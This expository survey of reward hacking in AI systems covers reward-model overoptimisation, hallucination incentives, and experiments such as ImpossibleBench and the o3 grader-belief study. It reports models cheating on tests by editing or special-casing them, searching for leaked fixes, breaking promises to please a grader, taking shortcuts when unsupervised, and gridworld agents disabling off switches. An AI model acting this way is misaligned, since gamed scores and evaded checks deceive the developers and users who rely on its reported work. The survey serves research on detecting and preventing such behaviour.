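*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a later definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which starts from a reference policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. The proxy is hackable if maximising it leads to a lower true return than the reference policy. This definition resembles Neth's question of whether people end up worse off than they started. It is also closer to what a developer needs to know, because a proxy can be hackable by the strict definition and still improve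 outcomes. Skalse and colleagues therefore recommend using learned rewards to find a policy in a controlled setting, and checking the policy itself before using it.

### How far a learned reward can be pushed

Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, so developers of language models often base the reward on people's judgements. People compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns to predict which one they will prefer. Developers then train the language model to score highly with the reward model. If this training goes too far, the true quality of the answers starts to fall, which researchers call *overoptimisation*.

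Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true score changes during optimisation. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, then optimised against a proxy and checked each result with the gold model.

They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The other method was reinforcement learning. They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution of answers is from the original one. For best-of-n it is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, using natural logarithms. If *d* is the square root of the divergence, the gold score *R*, measured from the original model's average, follows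 these curves:

- best-of-n: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here α controls the initial gain and β controls how quickly further optimisation erodes it. Each method has its own α and β. The table shows the best-of-n curve for α = 1 and β = 0.2, values chosen only for illustration.

| Answers sampled (*n*) | KL divergence | *d* | Gold score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
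| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.82 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

The best-of-n curve peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1), where the gold score is β times *d*. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to *n* = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails very close to *d* = 0, where it implies an infinitely steep gain.

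Larger reward models had a smaller β, so developers could optimise against them for longer. More comparisons also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models did little better than chance. Making the language model larger hardly changed where the gold score peaked, whereas larger networks did make a difference in Pan and colleagues' traffic tasks. But Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes. A penalty for moving away from the original model, which is a common safeguard, had much the same effect as stopping training early.

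They suggest two reasons why the gold score falls short of the proxy. The first is ordinary noise. Picking the highest proxy score partly selects for lucky errors, as when a firm runs a single test on many models and picks the one that scores fairest. If the errors and the true quality are independent, bell-shaped and equally variable, only half of any gain in the proxy is real. This noise shrinks the gain but cannot turn it into a loss.

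The decline probably comes mainly from answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length stops improving the answers. Gao and colleagues compare this to the omitted attributes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

Collecting new human comparisons during training should delay the peak in the gold score. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance into *k* rounds, each with a new reward model, would add β*d* log *k* to the gold score. By their formula, the peak would then be *k* times as far away and *k* times as high. This assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up, which cannot hold for ever.

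In all these results, the gold model stands in for the truth. With real people, there is a further gap between what they prefer when comparing answers and what they want. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball.

Some training methods learn from people's comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too, when quality is measured by how often GPT-4 prefers the model's answers. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Penalising long answers didn't solve overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

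Gao and colleagues did not find a clean rule for the effect of the number of comparisons, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives one. The largest possible gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of *K* and log *M*, where *K* is the allowed KL divergence and *M* is the number of comparisons.

This is because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers and give no information about the rest. If quality follows a bell curve, even someone who could rank those answers perfectly would gain no more than √(2 log(1 + 2*M*)) standard deviations by picking the best one. With 600 comparisons this limit is 3.8 standard deviations, and with 300,000 it is only 5.2. Developers should therefore let *K* grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, since a smaller *K* wastes some of the possible gain and a larger one risks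 overoptimisation.

Tests with a gold model of 70 billion parameters supported slow growth of this kind. For the two larger sizes of proxy model, the square root of log *M* fitted better than the alternatives when the comparisons contained no errors. For the smallest, log *M* without the square root fitted about equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the diminishing returns. The theorem limits the gain but doesn't explain why the true score later falls. In this theoretical model, if the proxy gave every answer its correct expected quality, the true score would level off rather than fall.

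### Treating means as ends

Besides being noisy, human comparisons don't show whether a person values something for itself or for what it leads to. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may like the taste, or may dislike it but want to be healthy. In the second case, a system that learns that vegetables are good in themselves has mistaken a means for an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even a slight mistake of this kind can lead to the worst possible policy.

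The example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. When it tries to leave, it has a small probability of reaching a stepping stone, where the reward is −1. It can stay there indefinitely or move to the goal, which has a large reward, after which it returns to the common state.

Suppose the chance of reaching the stepping stone is 1% per step and the goal is worth 100. A proxy reward matches the true reward except at the stepping stone, where it is 1 instead of −1.

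| Policy | Average true reward per step | Average proxy reward per step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep heading for the goal | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Stay on the stepping stone | −1 | 1 |
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |

A reward error of 2 on a scale that goes up to 100 makes the worst policy look like the best, because the agent can collect the small false reward at every step but can reach the goal only about once every 102 steps. Potential-based shaping would avoid the problem, because an agent that stays still makes no progress and so earns no bonus.

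A common method of learning rewards can cause this error by itself. It assumes that people choose between two short stretches of behaviour only by the rewards within them, but people also consider what is likely to happen next. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people do this when comparing single steps, then with enough comparisons the learned reward for each state equals its whole future value plus a constant. The method then treats all of a state's usefulness as a means as if it were value in itself.

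The theorem about slight errors covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar problems wherever the agent can rarely revisit the goal but can easily remain at an unrewarding stage on the way to it. They cite an earlier experiment with the game Montezuma's Revenge, in which an agent with a learned reward climbed a ladder towards a key and then stayed at the top rung. They also imagine an AI therapist that is rewarded for helping patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder resist a compulsion for a minute. It might keep repeating this exercise instead of curing them, because cured patients no longer need the exercise.

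### Gridworlds for language-model agents

The AI Safety Gridworlds are small grid-based environments from 2017 that test for failures like these. Some of them have both an *observed reward*, which the agent receives, and a *hidden reward*, which measures what the designer wanted. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, June 2026) rebuilt the environments as text and tested four language models from 2025. The prompt described the grid and the available actions but not the goal or the reward.

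| Environment | Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Absent Supervisor | GPT-5-mini | 28.1 | 13.4 |
| Tomato Watering | GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| Boat Race | GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Boat Race | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| Safe Interruptibility | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | −1.6 | 41.3 |

In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present, but the hidden reward always counts it as a violation. All four models took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was present. In Tomato Watering, the agent can change its own score by using a bucket that makes all the plants look watered.

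In Boat Race, the agent is supposed to complete laps and earns points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. GPT-5-mini ended up stepping back and forth across one tile, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps. Safe Interruptibility tests whether the agent avoids a tile that could shut it down. The Qwen model earned a high hidden reward there by accident, because it mistook the tile for an object to collect and walked into it.

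These models' scores are weak evidence that optimisation causes the failures, because a model that doesn't know its goal may just be confused. When Çağatan and Zhao told another Qwen model to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from −9.1 to 22.0. This was still less than half of what Qwen3-235B-Thinking achieved without instructions, so missing instructions explain only part of the difference.

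In the more informative training experiments, Çağatan and Zhao trained four smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the observed reward. Before training, the models did badly on both observed and hidden reward, with no such gap between the two. After training on Boat Race, the two largest models earned about 22 in observed reward and almost no hidden reward, because they had learned to step back and forth.

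In Absent Supervisor, the smaller models' observed reward rose while their hidden reward stayed near zero. Training raised the 14-billion-parameter model's observed reward to about 40 and its hidden reward to about 25, but the model still took the forbidden shortcut when the supervisor was absent.

Çağatan and Zhao attribute these failures to poor exploration. The models are competent enough to find a rewarding strategy almost at once, and training reinforces it before they try anything else. Çağatan and Zhao tried giving credit for individual steps instead of whole runs, prompting the models to explore, showing them more of their own history, and rewarding randomness in their choices. None of these worked. The exploration prompt only delayed the shortcut, and a strong reward for randomness made the output incoherent.

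Poor exploration does explain a failure in Island Navigation, where the observed and hidden rewards are the same. The smaller models wrongly treated water as the goal and learned to drown quickly, since this lost them fewer points than wandering. One run of the largest model found the real goal and scored close to the maximum.

In the other two environments, the observed reward also fails to favour the intended behaviour. In Boat Race, stepping back and forth earned about as much observed reward as Qwen3-235B-Thinking got for completing laps, so an agent that discovered laps would have had little reason to switch. In Absent Supervisor, the longer route takes extra steps and earns nothing in return when the supervisor is away, so an agent that explored thoroughly would learn to avoid it.

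## Language models trained and tested on checkable scores

Developers now train language models on large numbers of problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with a known result or coding tasks with a set of tests. In this method, called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, an answer earns a reward only if it passes the check. The Chinese company DeepSeek explains in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it relied on such checks for reasoning tasks because models tend to game learned reward models in long training runs.

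A checkable score is harder to fool than a reward model, but it still measures only part of what people want. They also want a model to admit when it doesn't know something, reason in a way they can follow, solve the problem rather than work around it, and write code that is safe and easy to change.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Suppose a model is 30% sure of the answer to a question. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess has an expected score of 0.3 and "I don't know" scores 0. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that admitting ignorance is never the best response under this kind of grading, whatever a model believes about the right answer. Optimising for the score therefore discourages a model from admitting ignorance, even when a guess has only a 1% chance of being right.

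Kalai and colleagues propose penalising wrong answers. Each question would include an instruction to answer only if the model's confidence is above some threshold *t*, and a mistake would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*.

| Threshold | Penalty for a mistake | Expected score of a guess at 30% confidence | Expected score of an answer at 80% confidence |
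| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

Even a penalty of half a point would make the 30% guess a bad bet.

The grading rule can also determine which of two models scores higher. Suppose two models can each correctly answer 70 of 100 questions, and their guesses on the other 30 would be right 30% of the time. A model that guesses on those 30 scores 79 on average, while one that answers "I don't know" scores 70. If each wrong answer loses a point, the guessing model's average falls to 58 and the other model still scores 70.

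Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, a language model marks answers on a ten-point scale, but under its marking guide an admission of ignorance may still score lower than a fair answer that contains made-up facts. Kalai and colleagues doubt that extra tests for made-up facts will help much while the best-known leaderboards reward guessing, so they want the main benchmarks to adopt stated confidence thresholds.

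Grading may explain why models keep making false statements, but the errors begin earlier, when a model first learns to imitate a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues argue that this stage would produce errors even if the text contained none. A person's name doesn't indicate their birthday, so a model that has not learned the date cannot tell the true one from 364 false ones. For arbitrary facts like these, they expect the error rate to be at least the share of facts that appear only once in the text, so if 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% wrong. In Feldman's theory, a learner also had to memorise the examples that appeared only once.

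The argument about grading concerns incentives and doesn't measure how many of a released model's false statements result from developers trying to do well on benchmarks. An experiment that changes only the reward provides more direct evidence.

### Paying a model to report its confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a language model to give a confidence *q* between 0 and 1 with each answer. With *c* equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward was:

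reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

The squared term is the *Brier score*, a standard way to grade forecasts. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right:

- A model that claims 100% confidence earns 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, for an average of −0.4.
- A model that claims 0% confidence earns 0 either way.
- A model that claims 30% confidence earns 0.51 if it is right and −0.09 if it is wrong, for an average of 0.09.

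An honest report earns the most on average, *p*². Because *p*² rises with *p*, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right, so in theory the extra term does not reduce accuracy.

A logarithmic penalty also encourages a model to report its confidence honestly, but it can score deliberately wrong answers above honest ones. An answer with a 30% chance of being right, given with 30% confidence, scores about −0.31 on average, while an answer the model knows is wrong, given with zero confidence, scores 0.

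Damani and colleagues tested the Brier version on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They used questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs, and removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that the model often lacked information it needed. They then tried the model on six other question sets. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between the model's stated confidence and how often it was right.

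| Training | Accuracy on the trained task | Calibration error | Accuracy on other tasks | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None beyond the original model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correct answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with the Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier term nearly eliminated the calibration error on the trained task and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. Training for correct answers alone made calibration worse on the other tasks, as one would expect if the reward gives no weight to calibration. In a separate experiment on mathematics, the Brier term cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10.

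These results come from one small model, and an error of 0.21 on unfamiliar tasks is still large. The reward also trains the model to report doubt rather than decline to answer, because an honest answer earns at least zero on average and the model never gains by declining. Reporting doubt is enough only if users see the confidence figure and take it into account.

### How often leading models guess

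*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, made by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Its main score subtracts wrong answers from right ones and gives no points for questions the model declines, which is equivalent to a confidence threshold of 0.5. When the firm launched the test, it reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025).

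Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate". *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines this as the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined or answered only in part. The rates for October and November 2026 varied widely between leading models.

| Model and effort setting | Hallucination rate |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 4% |
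| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | 59% |

The last three figures come from Artificial Analysis's announcements about Gemini 4 Carbon in October and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The wide range among strong models suggests that the way developers build them doesn't make guessing inevitable. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% in late 2025, on the original version of the test.

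A model with a low hallucination rate can still give less reliable answers than one with a high rate. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest main score on the test, 67, and answers 79% of questions correctly. It must therefore get about 12% wrong, which is roughly 57% of the 21% it doesn't answer correctly, and that share is its hallucination rate. But about 87% of the answers it gives are right, ignoring partial answers. A cautious model that answers 20% of questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 8% gets only 6.4% of questions wrong, but these make up almost a quarter of the answers it gives.

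The rate also does not measure calibration. A model that answers only when it is at least 50% sure, as the main score encourages, will still sometimes be wrong, and each mistake raises its rate.

A stricter approach makes truthfulness a minimum requirement. In another Artificial Analysis test, which covers legal work, a document earns no credit if it contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion.

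### Reasoning that people can read

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. People read this reasoning to check the answer or look for signs of bad behaviour, but a reward for the final answer doesn't depend on whether people can follow the reasoning.

DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero with two rewards, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right format. The company put no constraints on the content of the reasoning because it suspected that human ways of reasoning might limit what the model could discover. During training, accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But the reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single response. DeepSeek attributes this to the model it started from, which had learned from text in several languages.

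For the next model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language. In a test on a model with 7 billion parameters, this kept the language stable. Performance was about the same on mathematics and slightly worse on coding, so readability conflicted only weakly with the score. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer reasoning they can read.

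The new reward is also a proxy. It counts words in the right language, so a muddled argument written entirely in English would receive the maximum score.

Training can push a model's behaviour in a consistent direction even where the reward is indifferent to it. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) reports that, as reinforcement learning continues, models tend to revert to reasoning in the dominant language of their original training text. Speakers of languages with little training text lost the ability to read the reasoning, and performance in those languages also fell severely.

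Readable reasoning can also be incomplete. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a finding by Anthropic about its model Claude Opus 4.8. A monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned grading. Rewarding the model for using the right language would not correct this omission.

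### Passing tests that no honest program can pass

A set of tests stands in for a working program. A model can pass by writing a correct program, but it may also be able to alter the tests or write code that recognises them and returns whatever they expect. The score alone doesn't reveal which it did. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, got round this by making honest success impossible:

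1. They took tasks from two existing benchmarks. LiveCodeBench has short, self-contained problems, and SWE-bench has real bugs in large software projects.
2. A language model changed the tests so that they contradicted the written task. In one version, a function that should return 4 had to return 5. In the other, it had to return both 4 and 5.
3. For SWE-bench, the researchers ran the known correct solution against the changed tests and discarded any changes that it still passed.
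4. They told each model to follow the written task rather than the tests, and counted every pass as cheating.

OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed result and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but on only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with one changed result. More capable models generally cheated more. Exceptions included Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

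The rates depended heavily on the instructions and on whether the model had another way to finish. The table covers tasks with contradictory tests.

| Change | Benchmark | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stricter instructions to stop and report faulty tests | LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | LiveCodeBench | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
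| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| An option to end the task and ask for human help | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| An option to end the task and ask for human help | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The option to ask for help is similar to giving credit for "I don't know". Without it, the models had to keep trying for a fixed number of turns, and got a report of the failed tests after each unsuccessful attempt. The option made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1.

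Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating, but the models then solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Letting models read the tests but not change them avoided that loss. This worked well against cheating by Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing the tests, but less well against models that cheated in other ways. Letting models submit several times with feedback raised their average success rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but also raised their cheating rate on the contradictory ones from 33% to 38%.

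Zhong and colleagues also used language models to detect cheating from records of the work. These monitors caught 86–89% of cases on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on SWE-bench, where the tasks were more complex.

The rates probably overstate how often a model would cheat on ordinary tasks, because it could not earn these points honestly. They are better evidence of what a model does when tests and instructions conflict.

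### Looking for the answer instead of working it out

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) studied tasks that were hard but possible. Developers often make training tasks by rewinding a software project to just before someone fixed a bug, then asking a model to fix it. If they do this carelessly, the real fix may still be on the machine. A model can then find that fix and use it to pass the hidden tests without understanding the bug.

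Gui prepared 20 such tasks from the large open-source projects Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM. He removed the later versions, blocked internet access and let the models read files but not change them. Eight models from the DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi, MiMo and MiniMax families attempted each task three times, as did Claude Opus 4.8, which served as a baseline.

Nearly every model searched for the answer on some tasks, usually after a legitimate attempt had stalled. The searches tended to start with the project's recorded history, then move to deleted material and finally to the rest of the machine. More models tended to search on the harder tasks. Two tasks had no searches, and both were among the easiest by Gui's measure.

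MiniMax M3.1 Flash made at least one suspicious search on nine of the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks. Kimi K2.7 did so on one, and Gui considers that search ordinary engineering. Claude Opus 4.8 made only that same search across all 20 tasks. Gui's tables combine the three runs, so they show where each behaviour occurred but not how often.

Some of these searches might be sensible outside a test. A programmer who has to fix a bug may save days by checking whether someone has already fixed it. Gui partly allows for this by counting a routine look through the project's history as honest work, along with any fix a model remembers from its training. Other searches are harder to excuse. In one run, a DeepSeek model reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and that the fix might still be on the machine, then searched for it.

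These attempts failed because the answer was not there, but they would raise a model's score on a benchmark that left the answers accessible. Gui cites an analysis by the coding-tool company Cursor, which found that one leading model had retrieved the existing fix in most of its successful solutions. The model's score fell substantially when the analysts blocked access to the project history and the web.

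Gui did not test OpenAI's models. Højmark and colleagues report that METR, an independent evaluator, found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The model had tried to use its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's hidden tests.

### Code that passes its tests but is insecure or hard to maintain

A model can solve a coding task without gaming the tests and still write poor code. For example, a function that looks up a customer's records by name may pass every test that uses an ordinary name, yet run a database command if an attacker types one instead. A model might also copy the same calculation into ten places, which passes the tests but means the next programmer to change it must find all ten. If the tests cover only normal use, these programs get the same score as secure and tidy ones.

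When an objective leaves out safety, safe and unsafe versions that pass the same tests get the same score. But if the safe version takes longer to write or is more likely to fail a test, training will favour the unsafe one.

One remedy is to change what is graded. SWE-bench checks whether a change to the code passes its tests. FrontierCode 2.0, made by the company Cognition, instead grades a change on whether the project's maintainers would accept it. Artificial Analysis runs this benchmark on 132 tasks in real open-source projects. Acceptance by maintainers can cover many things that nobody has listed, such as clear names and consistency with the rest of the code, but the score then depends on judgement as well as a mechanical check.

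Security works better as a minimum requirement, because one serious flaw can outweigh any amount of tidy code. A designer could test every program against a set of known attacks and reject any that fails. As with other constraints, this would protect only against the attacks in the set.

### A missing value, a learned shortcut or pleasing the grader?

The simplest explanation for all this behaviour is that the reward leaves something out. This fits guessing and mixing languages well, because adding the missing value to the reward largely restored that value on the training tasks. It also explains why a model might first learn to cheat on tests, but it explains less well why models search for answers that don't exist.

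Gui suggests that models learned to search like this from leaky training tasks, which rewarded them for finding the answer, and that they kept doing it in a sealed environment, where it no longer worked. As evidence, he notes that different models used similar sequences of commands. This is plausible, and in the gridworld experiments training did reinforce shortcuts that models happened to find. But Gui did not train any models, so he can't rule out that a capable model simply tries everything it can think of when it is stuck. A better test would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with the leaks and one without, and compare how they behave in a sealed environment.

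A third possibility is that models learn to work out what the grader wants and then provide it. Such a model differs from one with a fixed habit because its behaviour should change when its beliefs about the grader change. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used this to design a test:

1. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, the grader rewards completing the task at any cost, and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reverses these preferences.
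2. They trained one copy of a model on each set, so that the two copies held opposite beliefs.
3. They gave both copies the same task and compared what they did.

The grader and the leadership had to be in conflict because a model that knows only what the grader rewards may infer that its developers want the same thing, and follow the grader with good intentions. The researchers didn't state the preferences in the prompt because models often recognise such statements as a test. They checked the method on three models, one each trained to please the grader, the users and the leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model was trying to please.

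They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In the main task, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest, but could complete the task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Promises broken when the grader rewards completion | Promises broken when the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
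| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version mostly did what it believed the grader rewarded, even though the leadership wanted the opposite. Before it read any documents, it broke the promise about as often as the copy that believed the grader rewarded completion.

The researchers found a similar trend in 14 coding tests, where the conflicts were over harmless choices, such as which quotation marks to use. Sensitivity to the grader generally grew during training, while the balance between other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little. After a separate model, gpt-oss-120b, was trained to game its rewards, the average shift in its behaviour towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

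This is good evidence that beliefs about a grader can cause a model to break a promise, but it has limits. With the early version of o3, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its usual rate, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty. The documents therefore changed more than the model's beliefs about the grader. The strength of the trend also varied between the coding tests. The training run included no safety training, so the results don't show how the released o3 behaves.

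The three explanations are compatible but call for different remedies. If a value is merely missing, designers can add it to the reward. If models have learned to search for leaked answers, developers should seal the training environments. If a model does whatever it predicts its grader will reward, adding honesty to the reward may produce honest behaviour only where the model expects to be checked. Anyone who tested only with a grader that rewards honesty would take the 9% in the table for a success. Højmark and colleagues warn that more varied training might not help either, since a model that correctly predicts what the grader rewards can earn the same reward as one that shares its developers' aims.

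The first explanation has the best experimental support in the case of guessing, because the behaviour changed when Damani and colleagues changed the reward. The evidence on cheating on tests is more mixed. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% to 1% under stricter instructions, which suggests that some cheating comes from uncertainty about what the user wants. The much smaller fall on SWE-bench suggests that this uncertainty is not the only cause.

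### A sceptical review of the evidence

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed studies of eight properties that could contribute to people losing control of AI systems. Three of the reviewers scored each study on whether it measured the right thing, covered it fully and was likely to apply outside the experiment. The review rated the evidence on reward hacking as "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence points towards the property but has significant weaknesses. The rating is not an estimate of probability.

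The rating rests on only two studies. A 2025 study found that reasoning models gamed their task, but the reviewers had doubts about its prompts and its definition of the behaviour. A 2024 study trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward without being trained to, and further training did not eliminate this. But this happened less than 1% of the time, and only after an artificial course of training. Uuk and colleagues therefore question how readily either behaviour would arise under natural conditions.

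Their search for studies ended in August 2025, so the rating doesn't cover ImpossibleBench, Gui's experiment or the work on o3. These later studies resolve some of the doubts. In the main ImpossibleBench tests, GPT-5 cheated on more than half of the SWE-bench tasks, and Gui's models searched for answers although he had given them no special training. Other doubts remain, since contradictory tests are artificial and Gui chose his tasks for their difficulty. Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. Measuring how often they cheat in ordinary use would require records of everyday coding work, including easy tasks with sound tests.

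## Protecting values that nobody has written down

Designers can add a missing value to the objective only after someone notices it is missing. Several strategies are meant to protect values that no one has listed. They differ in their assumptions, guarantees and drawbacks.

| Strategy | Main assumption | Guarantee | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep unlisted things as they are | The present state is worth preserving | No loss of true utility, in a formal model | Blocks improvements as well as damage |
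| Treat the objective as evidence | The objective worked where the designer tested it | None in general | Avoids harmless new situations too |
| Optimise less | Ordinary behaviour rarely does serious harm | A limit on expected harm | Lower performance |
| Revise the objective | Designers can tell what they are losing | Steady improvement, in a formal model | Constant measurement |
| Rely on the system's judgement | The system knows what people want and acts on it | None | Hard to check |

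### Freezing whatever the objective omits

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a machine does harm by lowering omitted attributes to free resources for the listed ones. They prove that this harm disappears if the machine must keep every omitted attribute at its starting value and the proxy gives the correct value to the listed attributes, given those fixed levels. Any gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in true utility.

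In the recommender example, if the platform starts at (3, 3, 6, 6) and must keep diversity and well-being at 6, revenue and engagement can each rise to about 3.74. This raises true utility from 18 to 19.5. The best possible total is 20, and unrestricted optimisation of the same proxy ended at 14.1. A platform that starts at (2, 2, 2, 2) reaches only 17.6, because it must keep diversity and well-being at 2.

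A designer can't instruct a machine to preserve values that nobody has listed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that avoiding effects on a large, unknown set of attributes is hard. Researchers have therefore looked for penalties that discourage changes to the world in general.

### Penalising lost options

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) proposes subtracting a penalty from the agent's reward at each step. The penalty depends on how far the current state of the world is from a *baseline* state chosen for comparison. A penalty, unlike a ban on irreversible actions, lets the agent break eggs to make an omelette if the reward is large enough, but it can still stop the agent from breaking a vase to save a few seconds.

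Their measure, *relative reachability*, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach each possible state, compared with the baseline. If the agent pushes a box into a corner and can't get it out, the agent can no longer reach any state in which the box is somewhere else. Pushing the box along a wall leaves more states within reach, so the penalty is smaller.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with a set of *auxiliary* goals. The agent doesn't pursue these goals, but it keeps track of how well it could achieve each one. The method is called attainable utility preservation, and its penalty for an action is:

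penalty = λ × (sum of the changes in attainable value, ignoring sign) / (total attainable value after doing nothing)

Suppose that after doing nothing, the agent could earn 10 on one auxiliary goal and 6 on another. After pushing a crate into a corner, it could earn 4 and 5. The changes add up to 7 and the do-nothing values add up to 16, so with λ at 0.67 the penalty is 0.67 × 7/16, or about 0.29.

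The auxiliary goals can be random because very different goals often depend on the same things. Broken factory equipment makes almost any product harder to produce, including the one the designers wanted. In one of Turner and colleagues' small grid environments, five random goals were enough to prevent the side effect.

Their main experiment used five such environments, each testing for one failure: trapping a crate, bumping into a person, disabling an off switch, undoing a completed task, or interfering with something already under way.

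| Agent | Tests passed | What went wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No penalty | 2 of 5 | Trapped the crate, hit the person, disabled the switch |
| Relative reachability (original version) | 3 of 5 | Disabled the switch, undid its task |
| Attainable utility, compared with the starting state | 3 of 5 | Disabled the switch, blocked a pallet on its way to a person |
| Attainable utility, penalising only losses | 4 of 5 | Disabled the switch |
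| Attainable utility, full version | 5 of 5 | Nothing |

The off switch shows why the full version also penalises gains. An agent that avoids shutdown keeps its ability to pursue every auxiliary goal, so a penalty on losses alone does not discourage it from doing so. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), a later treatment of the method, explains more generally that penalising changes in both directions reduces the incentive to preserve particular capabilities. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that this penalty can also discourage an agent from making changes that people want.

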